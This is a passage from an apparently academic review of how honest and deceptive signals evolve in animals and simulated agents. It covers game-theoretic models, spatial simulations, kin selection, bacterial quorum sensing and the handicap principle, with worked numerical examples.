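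Noble suggests that some mobbing calls may involve a conflict of interest between sender and receiver. The caller benefits when others help it drive off a predator, but the helpers risk injury. They may keep responding because they evolved to help relatives and can't yet tell relatives' calls from those of other callers.

These results are less solid than the main ones. In the bonus version, listeners come out ahead once the bonus is included, so the conflict exists only if the signal's effects are counted alone. The slow-mutation result is harder to interpret. Noble found that thresholds averaged about 4 in both that version and the original, which he calls puzzling, so a lack of time for thresholds to rise does not easily explain the result.

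### Rivals who both lose by fighting

In a contest over a mate or a shelter, one animal's gain is the other's loss, but both have an interest in avoiding injury. Stags often settle contests by roaring, and mantis shrimps, which compete for cavities in coral reefs, often do so by spreading their claws.

Animals' interest in avoiding injury can reduce fighting without any signals. In Maynard Smith's hawk-dove game, hawks fight until they win or are badly hurt, and doves display but run if attacked. Suppose the prize adds 2 to an animal's score and injury subtracts 4. Two hawks average −1 each, two doves average 1 each, and a hawk that meets a dove scores 2 while the dove scores 0. A lone dove among hawks therefore does better than they do, as does a lone hawk among doves, and the population settles at half hawks and half doves. All the animals in this game are equally strong, so the doves'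 displays carry no information about strength. Peaceful contests in nature are therefore not good evidence of honest signalling on their own.

Some signals of strength are hard to fake. A large stag can roar at a lower pitch than a small one, and rivals can rely on that. The difficult case is a threat that any animal can produce. A newly moulted mantis shrimp has a soft shell and would lose a fight, but it can still scare off an intruder by spreading its claws.

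In 1985 Magnus Enquist published a model in which threats of this kind are free and still honest. Two rivals, each strong or weak, choose one of two signals and then decide whether to fight, pause before fighting or flee. Let V be the value of the prize, C the cost of a fight between equals, and D the cost to a weak animal of being attacked by a strong one. Honesty is stable if

V/2 − C > V − D, or equivalently D > V/2 + C

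If half of all rivals are strong, an honest weak animal averages (V/2 − C)/2, because it flees from strong rivals and fights weak ones. A weak animal that bluffs wins the whole prize from weak rivals, but strong ones attack it, so it averages (V − D)/2. With V = 6 and C = 1, honesty averages 1, while bluffing averages −2 if D is 10 and 1.5 if D is 3. So honesty can be the better strategy even when the signal itself carries no penalty, as long as a bluffer loses enough when it meets a strong rival.

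Other models, including two of mantis shrimps, allow some bluffing. Gardner and Morris (1989) found that if losing a fight and bluffing both reduce the animals' fitness only slightly compared with the benefit of the cavity they are fighting over, no strategy is stable, and the population cycles between periods of bluffing and relative honesty. Adams and Mesterton-Gibbons (1995) let strength vary continuously and found that the strongest and weakest animals should threaten, while those in between should not. A weak animal is in more danger if its threat fails, but it also has more to gain from a threat that works, because it would probably lose a fight.

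In 1995, Wheeler and de Bourcier simulated aggressive signalling between territorial animals. According to Noble, they concluded that reliable signals could evolve and last if they burdened the sender enough, for example long tails or tiring displays.

### Animals that can watch each other move

In most contest models, rivals exchange signals in one step and act in the next. Noble's thesis describes a simulation that runs closer to real time. Each of two animals has a position on a line from fleeing to attacking. It needs at least four time steps to get from the middle to either end, so its rival can see an attack or retreat coming. A small neural network controls each animal. The prize is worth 100, and an animal that loses more than 200 in one contest loses the fight. Each animal's strength is set at random for each contest, and it knows its own strength but not its rival's.

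Noble ran three versions, with ten runs of 5,000 generations each. In the "blind" version the animals couldn't see their rivals' movements. In the "unfakeable" version they could see both movements and strength. In the main version they could see only movements, so any information about strength had to come from behaviour.

If weak animals always backed down at once, the average payoff would be 50. Animals that could see a rival's strength reached nearly 40% of that. Animals that could see only its movements averaged less than zero, so nothing like a reliable, cost-free signal of strength had evolved. They still did somewhat better than blind animals. When strength varied continuously, fights to the end settled 28% of their contests, against 43.5% among blind animals. But those fights were no more likely to be between well-matched rivals (37% against 36%). If movements had revealed strength,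 weaker animals would have backed down, and a larger share of the remaining fights would have been between well-matched rivals. Seeing that a rival is about to attack is useful even without knowing how strong it is.

Some animals appeared to bluff. In a typical run, the strongest animals opened with the most aggressive move about 42% of the time, and the weakest did so about 25% of the time. But weaker animals won about as often in the blind version, where a bluff can't work, so it isn't clear that these moves fooled their opponents.

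When animals were simply strong or weak, strong ones nearly always opened aggressively and weak ones usually opened neutrally. A rival could learn something from the opening move, but the move was probably only a cue, because animals behaved very similarly when neither could see the other. Noble compares it to betting in poker, which can reveal a player's hand but is done to win money.

Noble also gave animals a separate channel that could have become a free signal, a way to judge a rival from the damage it inflicted, and a memory of its first move. None of these improved the animals' payoffs.

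Noble concludes that Enquist's condition probably didn't hold in his simulation. A weak animal could usually escape a strong one before being badly hurt, while a long fight between equals cost even the winner close to 200. He thinks the same is likely in nature. This is a reasonable argument about D and C, but the simulation could not realistically have supported Enquist. If an even fight costs about 200, D would have to be more than 250, and Noble's rules end a contest once an animal has lost just over 200. The result shows that the benefit to rivals of avoiding fights is not enough to make free honest threats evolve. Enquist could still be right about species in which a strong rival can injure a bluffer before it escapes.

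### Meeting the same animal again

Rivals in these models never meet again, or don't recognise each other if they do. Repeated interaction changes the incentives a lot. *Cheap talk when interests conflict* describes a game in which cheap honest signals can evolve if sender and receiver interact repeatedly, even though they rank the outcomes differently and have no interest in coordinating.

Suppose a false call gains the sender 3 once, being believed is worth 1 to it at each later meeting, and a listener that has been fooled never believes that sender again. If the chance of another meeting is always one half, the sender can expect one more meeting, so lying gains 3 and loses 1. If the chance is nine in ten, it can expect nine more, so lying gains 3 and loses 9. The sender does better by being honest if the chance of meeting again is above three quarters. Oliphant's agents also relied on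 partners who remembered, but senders in that case had nothing to gain by misleading anyone.

The listener must be able to recognise individuals and find out that it was fooled, which is more likely in monkeys than in moths. The paper's example is female rhesus macaques, which make honest, low-effort calls to ease interactions when their interests conflict. This fits the theory, but females in one group may also be relatives, and kinship could help keep their calls honest.

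### When only misleading pays

In the purest conflict, the sender gains only if the receiver is wrong. *When Less is More* (Vieira and Fontanari, 2025) models this with a coin toss. The sender sees the coin and reports the result, truthfully or not, and the receiver believes the report or assumes the opposite. Sending either report has no direct effect on payoffs. If the receiver gets the coin wrong, the sender gains bₛ and the receiver loses cᵣ. If the receiver gets it right, the receiver gains bᵣ and the sender loses cₛ.

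No combination of strategies is stable. Let x be the share of senders who lie and y the share of receivers who believe. In a very large population, the replicator equations are, apart from a constant that sets the speed,

dx/dt = (bₛ + cₛ) x(1 − x)(2y − 1)

dy/dt = −(bᵣ + cᵣ) y(1 − y)(2x − 1)

Lying spreads while more than half of receivers believe reports, and belief declines while more than half of senders lie. Suppose 80% of senders lie and 60% of receivers believe. Lying still works better than telling the truth, but doubters do much better than believers. Soon most receivers are doubters, and senders can mislead them by telling the truth. The population keeps circling the point where half of senders lie and half of receivers believe, and at that point a report carries no information.

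In finite populations, the cycle ends because chance eventually eliminates one strategy in each role. Vieira and Fontanari simulated populations of up to 1,000 senders and 1,000 receivers, who copied more successful players in the same role with a probability proportional to the difference in payoff. The time until the cycle ended grew only in proportion to the size of the population. They ran each setting 100,000 times to see which role won.

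The role with more at stake usually lost. A role's stake is the difference between its payoffs for winning and losing, which is bₛ + cₛ for senders and bᵣ + cᵣ for receivers. If senders have the larger stake, they copy winners more readily, so they are likely to become all liars or all truth-tellers first. The receiver strategy that beats the senders' fixed strategy then takes over. In the limit of very large populations, the role with less at stake always wins.

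This is surprising, because one would expect the side that adapts faster to have the advantage, but the result depends on the model having no way to bring back a lost strategy. If every sender lies and every receiver believes, a single doubting receiver would win every round, and Vieira and Fontanari's own analysis of large populations shows that doubters can invade. At the mutation rate in Noble's first simulation, a population of 100 would produce about one such mutant per generation, and the cycle would probably start again. Vieira and Fontanari's advice that manipulators do better with subtle, low-risk tactics than with high-stakes deception therefore depends on an outcome that mutation would soon reverse.

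## Kinship and local interaction

In Vieira and Fontanari's coin game, whatever helps the receiver hurts the sender. Relatives' interests are rarely so opposed, because each gains a little when the other does.

In the earlier example, the ground squirrel's call lowers her expected number of offspring by 0.2. Suppose five neighbours hear it and each gains 0.15. Two are full sisters, one is a half-sister and two are unrelated. Weighted by relatedness, their gains sum to 0.15 × (1/2 + 1/2 + 1/4), or about 0.19, which is slightly less than she loses, so selection doesn't favour calling. If one of the unrelated neighbours were a half-sister instead, the sum would be 0.225 and selection would favour calling. No single listener's weighted gain exceeds the caller's loss in either case, so whether calling spreads depends on everyone in earshot.

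Under Hamilton's rule, a false alarm spreads if the caller gains more than r times what the listener loses, where r is their relatedness. Suppose the caller gains 0.3 in fitness and the listener loses 0.4. If the listener is a full sister (r = 0.5), the caller's inclusive fitness rises by 0.1. If the listener is a clone (r = 1), it falls by 0.1. Kinship therefore means fewer lies benefit the caller, but full sisters can still gain by deceiving each other.

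### Shared genes, short dispersal and repeated meetings

Simulations that put animals on a grid usually have neighbours that share genes, offspring that settle close to their parents, and repeated meetings between the same animals. In nature, these conditions can occur separately. A songbird may spend a summer beside the same unrelated rival. Bacteria in a droplet may all be clones, although no cell can recognise another.

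Animals that settle near their parents tend to have relatives as neighbours and to meet the same neighbours repeatedly. An animal can then help its kin without being able to recognise them. Hamilton argued in 1964 that altruism could evolve this way in what he called "viscous" populations. Repeated meetings can also keep signals honest between unrelated animals, as in Oliphant's simulation, where partners remember earlier meetings.

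*Location, Location, Location* (Grim, Wardach and Beltrani, 2006) compares local and global reproduction, with local interaction in both. Each cell of a grid played 200 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma with each of its eight neighbours, using one of eight strategies that react only to the opponent's last move. In the global version, the highest-scoring cell then spread its strategy to a random 5% of cells, and unconditional defectors took over completely. In the local version, each cell copied its best-scoring neighbour if that neighbour had outscored it. Defectors spread at first, but two defectors earn only 200 each from a game, while two tit-for-tat players earn 600 each, so clusters of tit-for-tat players grew until they filled the grid.

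The same neighbours met 200 times in both versions, so repeated meetings were not enough. The comparison isn't entirely clean, because the global version copied only the top scorer, which is likely to be a defector with gullible neighbours. Tit-for-tat won Robert Axelrod's earlier tournaments, which were also global. Grim and colleagues report that simple signalling similarly arose when interaction and copying were local, but not when copying was global.

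### Islands of honesty

Local interaction can also favour honesty when signals are cost-free. Krakauer and Pagel (1995), in *Spatial Structure and the Evolution of Honest Cost-Free Signalling*, placed spatial limits on which signallers and receivers could interact and found "islands" of honesty in "seas" of dishonesty.

A toy example shows how such a mixture can last. Animals on a grid send messages to their eight neighbours and believe everything they hear. A true message is worth R to the hearer. A lie is worth 1 to the liar and nothing to the hearer. After each round, every animal copies its best-scoring neighbour if that neighbour did better than it did. In a population that mixes freely, liars always win, because they hear as many truths as anyone else and also profit from their lies. On the grid, the outcome depends on the border between honest animals and liars, which is straight in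 this table:

| Animal | Honest neighbours | Score | Score if R = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, inside the island | 8 | 8R | 24 |
| Honest, at the border | 5 | 5R | 15 |
| Liar, at the border | 3 | 3R + 8 | 17 |
| Liar, away from the border | 0 | 8 | 8 |

With R at 3, liars at the border score higher than the honest animals they face. But those honest animals also have neighbours inside the island who score 24, so they stay honest. The liars have no higher-scoring neighbour, so they keep lying and the border does not move. If R is above 4, honest animals at the border outscore the liars and the island grows. If R is below 1.6, the liars take over the island.

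This matches Krakauer and Pagel's finding that honesty does better the more receiving a signal affects fitness relative to sending one, for example when a listener's life is at stake and a liar gains only a meal. They also found that honesty can be favoured locally even when honest animals do worse on average across the population. An animal on a grid competes for space with its neighbours, so its success against them matters more than the population average.

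In these models, a lie usually affects one receiver at a time. Kumar, Chowdhary and colleagues (2021), in *Evolution of honesty in higher-order social networks*, let receivers interact in groups, so that one lie could affect several of them. Honesty could still evolve, at least when the groups were small compared with the whole network.

### When relatives compete for the same place

Hamilton's rule in its simplest form does not account for where the extra offspring will live. The ground squirrel whose call reduced her own offspring by 0.2 and increased her full sister's by 0.6 came out 0.1 ahead, but only if the 0.4 extra young disperse widely and displace strangers. If they all stay and the area has a fixed number of burrows, they displace locals. If those locals are also related to the caller by 1/2, she loses another 0.2 and ends up 0.1 behind.

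More generally, the effect of a call on the caller's inclusive fitness is

r × B − C − q × (B − C)

where q is her relatedness to the animals that the extra offspring displace. If q equals r, this simplifies to −(1 − r) × C. Unless the listener is a clone, the call then doesn't pay, however much the listener gains.

Noble, Di Paolo and Bullock, in *Adaptive Factors in the Evolution of Signalling Systems*, trace this argument to work published in 1992 by Peter Taylor and by David Sloan Wilson and colleagues. The benefit of living among relatives can disappear when animals disperse over the same distance as they interact. It can survive if they help close neighbours but compete over a wider area, which may be another reason why Ackley and Littman's festivals helped. Both outcomes are consistent with Hamilton, because relatedness (r) is measured against an average. If an animal competes only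 with neighbours that are all equally related to it, none of them is closer than average and r is effectively zero.

### What space and whole animals add

Simulations on a grid can give different results from equations because the two treat animals differently, as Ezequiel Di Paolo showed in 2000. In his game, an animal finds food and makes one of two signals, and another animal makes one of two responses. Two of the four combinations of signal and response lead the second animal to the food, and the two share it equally. In the other two, the finder keeps a proportion c, between half and all of the food. Each animal inherits one signal and one response, and neither has a fixed meaning. If strategies are random, half of all encounters end in equal sharing.

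Di Paolo analysed several versions of this game:

| Version | Result |
|---|---|
| Equations, infinite population, no space | Strategies replace one another in an endless cycle |
| Equations, finite population with noise, no space | Two strategies settle at half each; sharing stays at 50% |
| Equations with space and local food | Clusters form, but strategies cycle inside them; sharing stays around 50% |
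| Simulated individuals, no space | Strategies cycle |
| Simulated individuals in space | Sharing is well above 50% if the conflict is mild |

In the last version, sharing was common when c was only slightly above 0.5. It declined steadily as c rose and was back to 50% at about c = 0.65, where a finder that keeps its food gets 30% more than one that shares. There were only five runs at each value of c, but the trend was very regular.

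Noble and colleagues explain this by how animals cluster. The young of animals near the edge often land outside the cluster, where they have too few neighbours to survive, so most lasting lineages start near the centre. Food is poorer at the centre, and animals there respond to other finders more often. Animals that don't share can invade, but once several live close together, they can't get enough energy and die out. The sharers then move back into the gap, or the cluster splits in two.

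This requires modelling individual animals as well as space. In the spatial equations, the number of invaders in a spot can fall to a hundredth of an animal and then recover as the food grows back, whereas in the simulation the last invader dies and its strategy disappears from that spot.

The simulation shows that local competition doesn't always cancel the benefits of living close together. It is less clear how much kinship contributes. Noble and colleagues write that the result could be described as kin selection, as selection between groups within a cluster, or as reciprocity, and a simple estimate of genetic relatedness was inconclusive. All three descriptions leave out the animals' effect on their own food supply, which the result depends on.

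### A test in living bacteria

Popat, Pollitt and colleagues (2015), in *Conflict of interest and signal interference lead to the breakdown of honest signaling*, varied relatedness in the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. Its cells release a signal molecule, and cells that take it up make more of it, along with enzymes that digest protein outside the cell. The signal's concentration roughly indicates how crowded a cell's surroundings are, which matters because neighbouring cells share the digested food. This process is called quorum sensing. Making signal and enzymes uses a cell's own resources, so a cell can gain by making less of either. It could also coerce its neighbours into producing more enzymes by making a lot of signal, while producing few enzymes itself.

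The researchers started with a single clone and fed it mainly protein, so that cells needed the enzymes to grow well. Each population was split between ten tubes. After 24 hours they mixed the contents of the tubes, spread the mixture on plates and picked colonies to start the next round. Each tube started with 1, 2 or 10 colonies, depending on the treatment. If the colonies are a random sample, average relatedness within a tube is about 1, 1/2 or 1/10, counting a cell's own clone. Each treatment had five populations, and the experiment ran for 20 rounds, or about 120 bacterial generations.

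With one founder per tube, growth, enzyme production and the activity of a signalling gene all rose above the ancestor's levels. With two founders, none changed significantly. With ten, all three fell, and the cells also responded less to added signal. A cheat alone in a tube grows badly and leaves few cells for the next round, but a cheat among nine other founders can live off their enzymes.

Signalling rose above the ancestor's level with one founder per tube, so it probably wasn't declining in every treatment. A general decline could have been faster with ten founders, because more founders make the population effectively larger and selection is more efficient in larger populations. Mixing the tubes let a successful tube spread at the expense of the others, so relatives were not competing only with one another. The experiment is good evidence that relatedness protects signalling under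 those conditions, but it doesn't test what happens when competition is mostly local.

It also failed to confirm a more specific prediction from a 2001 model by Sam Brown and Rufus Johnstone, that signalling should peak at intermediate relatedness, where cells gain by coercing neighbours that are not closely related enough to spare. Popat and colleagues showed that coercion could work. A mutant that neither signalled nor responded outgrew normal cells when it made up 5% of a mixed culture, and its advantage increased when they added synthetic signal. But no coercive cells evolved, and signalling declined as relatedness fell.

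The model treated signalling and responding as traits that evolve separately. But in these bacteria, taking up signal makes a cell produce more of it, so a mutant that responds less tends to signal less too. Popat and colleagues suggest that this link held back coercion. This is plausible, but they tested only one intermediate level of relatedness, and 120 generations may be too few to break such a link.

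Signalling can decline even among clones. In a fourth treatment, with one founder per tube, Popat and colleagues added so much synthetic signal that its concentration no longer showed how crowded the cells were. These populations evolved to make less signal of their own, but their enzyme production didn't change. This led the researchers to suspect that excess signal is itself harmful to cells, which makes the result weaker evidence that cells were discounting an unreliable signal.

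### Choosing partners

Signals can also become informative without kinship, through whom an animal meets. Fulker, Forber and colleagues (2022), in *Spontaneous emergence of groups and signaling diversity in dynamic networks*, simulated 100 agents that choose whom to visit. Both partners score when the receiver's act fits the state. Each agent learns from its payoffs which signals and responses work and which partners to revisit. There are no births, so agents inherit nothing from one another.

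After a million rounds, the agents had formed separate groups that communicated well, and in 1,000 simulations no agent ended up mainly using uninformative signals. In 87% of the simulations, at least one group used two opposite codes. Some members send x for food but read it as predator, and the others send x for predator but read it as food. Agents would always misunderstand their own type but always understand the other, so each type learns to visit the other. An eavesdropper that hears only x can't tell whether it means food or predator. This arrangement would not last in a population that mixes at random, because agents would often meet their own type.

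None of these agents has a reason to lie. *The Co-evolution of Costly Signaling and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (2026) does include conflicting interests, but its agents have fixed neighbours. On a 40 by 40 grid, they combined signalling with games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma and the snowdrift game, in which each player would rather leave the work to the other but would do it alone if necessary. Local interaction raised cooperation in both games, although without signals it often lowers cooperation in the snowdrift game. The paper attributes the difference to local conventions about which signals mark a cooperative partner.

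Free choice of partners might do more to discourage lying, since an agent could stop visiting anyone who had misled it. Fulker and colleagues leave games with conflicting interests to future work. Their agents choose whom they visit but can't turn visitors away, so a liar that nobody visits could still visit others.

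## Signal cost, handicaps and trade-offs

Choosing partners by experience takes repeated meetings. A female choosing a mate may watch an unfamiliar male for a few minutes and never see him again, and she can't see directly how healthy he is. In 1975 the biologist Amotz Zahavi argued that she can still rely on his display if the display is a burden. A peacock with a huge train has shown that he can survive despite it.

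Zahavi thought that showy traits, which he called handicaps, evolved because they harm their owners, whereas Charles Darwin thought they evolved despite that harm. Zahavi later extended the idea to all animal signals. According to his handicap principle, receivers respond only to reliable signals, signals are reliable only if they are costly, and an animal proves that it has a resource or ability by wasting some of it.

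Many biologists were unconvinced. Maynard Smith objected in 1976 that a female who chose a handicapped male would pass the handicap on to her sons. Zahavi's account was also loose enough to allow several readings, and Grafen (1990), in *Biological Signals as Handicaps*, distinguished four:

- Males grow the display whatever their quality, and fewer of the weak ones survive with it.
- The display reveals quality directly, as a race reveals who is fit.
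- Only males in good condition can grow the display.
- Any male can grow a display of any size, but a large one isn't worth it for a weak male.

Mathematical modellers had the most trouble with the first reading, in which the display is simply a survival test. Noble's *When Does the Handicap Principle Work* nevertheless reports an evolutionary simulation in which the first three readings all worked under certain conditions. Grafen's model, built on the last reading, persuaded most biologists that Zahavi was right.

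### What Grafen assumed and what he proved

In Grafen's model, each male has a quality, q, that he can't change and females can't see. He chooses a display level, a. A female sees the display and gives him a rating, p, her estimate of his quality, and she does best when that estimate is right. A male's strategy is a rule for turning quality into display, and a female's is a rule for turning display into a rating.

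Grafen made three assumptions about a male's fitness:

1. Displaying more lowers it, if his rating stays the same.
2. A higher rating raises it.
3. The loss from displaying slightly more, relative to the gain from a slightly higher rating, is smaller for better males.

From these he proved that there is an ESS in which better males display more and females judge every male correctly. He also argued the converse, starting from any stable system in which better males display more and a higher rating helps a male. Females must be rating males correctly, or selection would change how they rate them. A male who displayed a little more would get a higher rating, so the extra display must lower his fitness in some other way, or he would already be doing it. Since good and poor males get the same rating for the same display but settle on different displays, a little more display must lower a good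 male's fitness less.

If display cost every male the same, and all males benefited equally from a high rating, females would learn nothing from the display. Communication similarly broke down in Noble's variant where senders benefited from a response in any state.

Grafen's worked example uses the fitness function

w = pʳ × qᵃ

Here q is a male's chance of surviving with the smallest possible display, which has level 1. Displaying more raises q to a higher power, which makes survival less likely. The number of mates he gets if he survives is proportional to pʳ, where r measures how choosy females are. It is roughly as if each female picked the best of r + 1 males. If the worst male has quality q₀, the stable display is

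a = 1 − r × ln(ln q / ln q₀)

With r = 3 and q₀ = 0.2, this works out as follows (fitness is multiplied by 1,000):

| Male's quality | Display level | Chance of surviving | Fitness | Fitness if he copied the 0.8 male's display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 20% | 1.6 | 0.007 |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 9% | 10.8 | 4.2 |
| 0.8 | 6.9 | 21% | 109 | 109 |

A male of quality 0.5 who copied the best male's display would get about four times as many mates if he survived, but his chance of surviving would fall from 9% to less than 1%. For the same rating, the ratio in the third assumption is about three times as large for him as for the male of quality 0.8. The best male's chance of surviving also falls, from 80% with the smallest display to 21% with the one he needs.

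When the worst male has a quality of 0.2, a male of quality 0.8 has to display at level 6.9 because of all the males below him. Each male has to display enough that a slightly worse one won't copy him, and these margins add up. If the worst male had a quality of 0.05, the same male would have to display at level 8.8. Grafen suggests that biologists comparing species with more and less exaggerated displays should look at how bad the worst males are.

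He also dealt with Maynard Smith's objection, in a version where females care about a male's chances of survival after his display has reduced them. Males then display less, but their displays still track their quality.

The table also shows why a biologist can't measure the cost of a display by comparing males. Males with the largest displays survive slightly better than males with the smallest, although display harms all of them. Grafen expected display, quality, attractiveness and overall fitness to rise together in a stable population.

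His model covers persuasion, where the sender wants as high a rating as possible, but not signals between worker bees that want the same thing. He expected some cheating, for instance by a group of males that lost unusually little fitness by displaying, given their quality. But he concluded that any trait that signals quality must be a handicap, and that persuasive signalling necessarily involves waste.

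### An honest signal that nobody pays for

Hurd tested this conclusion on the smallest game he could build, with two kinds of sender, two acts and two responses. In *Communication in Discrete Action–Response Games*, every sender wants the receiver to accept it, and the receiver does best by accepting only high-quality senders. Let V be what acceptance is worth to a sender, Cₕ the net cost of the signal to a high-quality sender, and Cₗ its net cost to a low-quality one. Honest signalling is stable if

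Cₗ > V > Cₕ

A high-quality sender then gains by signalling and a low-quality sender does not. The condition doesn't require Cₕ to be positive.

Suppose that any male bird gains 3 if a female accepts him. A high-quality male can grow a long tail without losing anything, but a low-quality male would lose 5 because he would have to take resources away from his immune system. Females accept only males with long tails. Any male without a long tail gets 0. With one, a high-quality male gets 3 and a low-quality male gets −2, so only high-quality males grow long tails. Females would lose by accepting short-tailed males or rejecting long-tailed ones. Every male signals honestly and none loses anything, because only a low-quality male who grew a long tail would suffer the loss.

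The honest sender can even benefit from the signal itself. If long tails helped high-quality males fly and so added 1 to their fitness, Cₕ would be −1 and honesty would still be stable. Hurd calls this an "anti-handicap". He concedes that such a tail might be better described as a cue, since the males would grow it whether or not females were looking.

A signal can be dishonest even if it lowers the fitness of honest senders and lowers that of worse senders more. Suppose a long tail lowers a high-quality male's fitness by 2 and a low-quality male's by 2.5. If both still gain more than they lose by growing one, a long tail carries no information about quality.

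Hurd thought cost-free signals were unlikely where quality and display vary continuously. In his game, a low-quality male has to make one large jump to pass for a high-quality one, and that jump can be costly even if the honest male's signal is not. In Grafen's model, a male has rivals only slightly worse than himself, who need only a slightly larger display to pass for him.

### What evolved from different starting points

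Hurd assumed that acceptance was worth the same to every sender. Bullock dropped this assumption in *An exploration of signalling behaviour by both analytic and simulation means*. If acceptance is worth Vₕ to a high-state sender and Vₗ to a low-state one, and signalling costs them Cₕ and Cₗ, honesty is stable when Vₕ > Cₕ and Cₗ > Vₗ. The capuchin example with a call cost of 2.5 meets this condition, even though true and false alarms cost the caller the same.

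Signalling can even lower an honest sender's fitness more than it would lower a cheat's. Suppose that food adds 50 to a hungry chick's fitness and 30 to a well-fed chick's, and that begging lowers the hungry chick's fitness by 45, because it is weak, and the well-fed chick's by 35. The hungry chick gains 5 by begging, and the well-fed one would lose 5. Begging is therefore honest even though it harms the hungry chick more, which contradicts Grafen's claim that signals must lower the fitness of worse senders more. Here "high" means needy, as in a model of begging that Charles Godfray published in 1991. In that model, begging lowers every chick's fitness by the same amount, and honesty depends on hungrier chicks benefiting more from a meal.

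Bullock then simulated the game to see which stable outcomes a population would reach. Each cell of a 25 by 25 grid held one sender and one receiver. Senders were randomly in the high or low state and inherited a rule for when to signal, and receivers inherited a rule for how to respond. After each round, every newborn took its rule from the fittest of six candidate parents, mostly from nearby cells, and each binary digit of the rule had a 1% chance of mutating. Bullock ran populations for 500 generations with 576 combinations of signal costs and three sets of values for Vₕ and Vₗ. Some populations started with random strategies, some with honest senders and receivers who believed them, and some with senders who never signalled and receivers who never responded.

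Where his condition held, populations that started honest always stayed honest, even when the signal cost honest senders more than it would have cost cheats. Populations with random starting strategies usually became honest too, but often failed to when acceptance was worth more to high-state senders. In the populations that did not become honest, most senders stayed silent, a fluctuating minority signalled only in the low state, and receivers mostly responded to silence.

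This is odd, because high-state senders have the most to gain from an honest signal in these cases. A likely explanation is that once receivers respond to silence, a sender that signals loses the response and also bears the signal cost. High-state senders usually lose more by signalling, so selection removes them faster and most of the remaining signals come from low-state senders. Receivers then have a reason to ignore signals and respond to silence. Two opposite conventions are therefore possible, and a population can drift into the one in which no sender benefits from signalling.

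Signalling also persisted in some populations where low-state senders could benefit from it. If the net benefit of signalling was greater in the high state than in the low one, a fluctuating mixture of honest senders and bluffers evolved, and most receivers kept responding to signals. This partly honest signalling resembles the hybrid equilibrium in the capuchin example. An ESS calculation would miss these populations because they never settle at a single point.

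Bullock also generalised Grafen's continuous model and simulated it in *A continuous evolutionary simulation model of the attainability of honest signalling equilibria* (1998). Again, some stable outcomes were not handicaps, and honest signals did not have to be extravagant. But honest outcomes had relatively small basins of attraction, so populations reached them from only a limited range of starting points. Grafen's proof that an honest ESS exists therefore gives little reason to expect a population to reach it.

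If honesty doesn't require extravagance, why do animals have so many extravagant displays? Bullock (2011), in *An evolutionary advantage for extravagant honesty*, simulated senders that could signal honestly through either of two channels, as if a bird could show its quality by its tail or its song. Evolution favoured the channel in which the stable displays were larger. Extravagant signals may be common because they evolve more easily, even though modest ones would be just as stable once they had evolved. This may be because larger displays differ more between good and bad senders, so receivers can learn something from them before the signalling is well developed.

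### Trade-offs instead of costs

Hurd's doubt about continuous signals left some room for Zahavi's argument, because most animal displays vary by degree. In *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023) tried to close this gap by looking for every cost function that would keep signals honest in a continuous game, instead of choosing one and working out its consequences.

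In their game a sender asks for an amount z of some resource, such as food from its parents, and gains B(z) from it. The receiver does best by giving ẑ, which depends on the sender's quality or need. The sender would like more than ẑ. To make it ask for exactly ẑ, something about the signal must change its fitness by an amount T, which Számadó and colleagues call a trade-off function. When fitness effects add up, T must have the form

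T = D − B′(ẑ)(z − ẑ) − (½B″(ẑ) + ε)(z − ẑ)² + …

where B′ and B″ are the first and second derivatives of B, ε is any positive number, and the remaining terms can be anything. Adding T to B cancels B's slope at ẑ and makes the total curve downwards there, so the sender does worse if it asks for a little more or a little less.

D is what an honest sender gains or loses by signalling, and it can take any value. D is the same whatever amount the sender asks for, so it can't affect which amount is best.

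Suppose a hungry chick's gain from z units of food is 6z − z², so that it would like 3 units, while its parents do best by giving it 2. With D = 0, ε = 1 and no further terms, the formula gives T = −2(z − 2):

| Units the chick begs for | Gain from the food | Effect of the begging itself | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | +2 | 7 |
| 2 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| 3 | 9 | −2 | 7 |

The chick does best by begging for 2 units, which doesn't lower its fitness. Adding 4 to its fitness in every row, or subtracting 4, wouldn't change its best choice. Whether chicks stay honest therefore depends on how the harm from begging changes when they ask for more than their parents want to give, not on how much fitness honest chicks lose by begging.

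Grafen's result differs because he also assumed that the worst sender makes no signal and bears no cost, which fixes D for that sender. If cost always rises with signalling, every better sender must then bear some cost. Both assumptions are reasonable for many displays, but honesty does not require them. Számadó and colleagues extended their result to games where fitness is survival multiplied by reproduction, as in Grafen's example, and again found honest outcomes in which signals had no cost or were even beneficial.

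They acknowledge that such calculations don't determine how strong honest signals will be, or whether a population would reach an honest outcome rather than settle at a partly dishonest one. Simulations like Bullock's are needed to answer these questions.

Számadó, Zachar and Penn (2025), in *A general signalling theory*, developed this result into signalling trade-off theory. A trade-off exists when an animal can't increase one thing, such as mating success, without reducing another, such as survival. Signals are honest when the trade-off is worse for animals that would gain by exaggerating, and deception becomes possible when that difference disappears. They want biologists to drop the handicap principle and study signals like other traits that compete for an animal's resources. Selection should then make signals efficient, and an honest sender should use no more resources than it needs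 to.

They also argue that decades of research have produced no clear evidence that honest signals are wasteful. Begging calls use less energy than biologists often assumed, and studies have found that a peacock's train doesn't hinder his movement. Some of their other evidence is weaker. They cite a finding that peacocks with longer trains take off faster, but as Grafen pointed out, better males may have larger displays and also do better at everything else. They also argue that Malte Andersson's 1982 experiment, which changed the tail lengths of male widowbirds, contradicts the handicap principle because long tails benefited the males. But Grafen's model also predicts that a longer tail will bring a male more mates. To contradict it, the experiment would have to show that males with lengthened tails did better overall, after counting any effect on their survival.

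### What is left of the handicap

The best defence of handicaps drops Zahavi's general claim. In *Honest signalling made simple*, Chisausky, Bergstrom and colleagues accept that the handicap principle is false if it means that all honest signals must be costly. They defend a narrower handicap hypothesis, in which a signal that costs some senders more than others can be honest and its honest senders can pay substantial costs. This hypothesis is mathematically sound, and Grafen's example illustrates it, but fieldwork is needed to find out whether it describes many real animals.

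On this account, handicaps and cost-free signals are two ends of one range. If the cost of a signal rises smoothly with its strength, honest senders bear that cost. If the cost stays low and then rises steeply where the signal would be false, honest senders bear little or none. The cost may come from making the signal or from the behaviour of others, as when paper wasps attack a weak wasp that has the facial markings of a strong one.

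Even signals that seem impossible to fake may just not be worth faking. Small stags could in principle evolve longer necks and roar as deeply as large ones, but they would probably lose far more in other ways than they gained by deceiving rivals. The exceptions are signals that display the quality itself, such as a dance that shows females how agile a bird is because only an agile bird can perform it.

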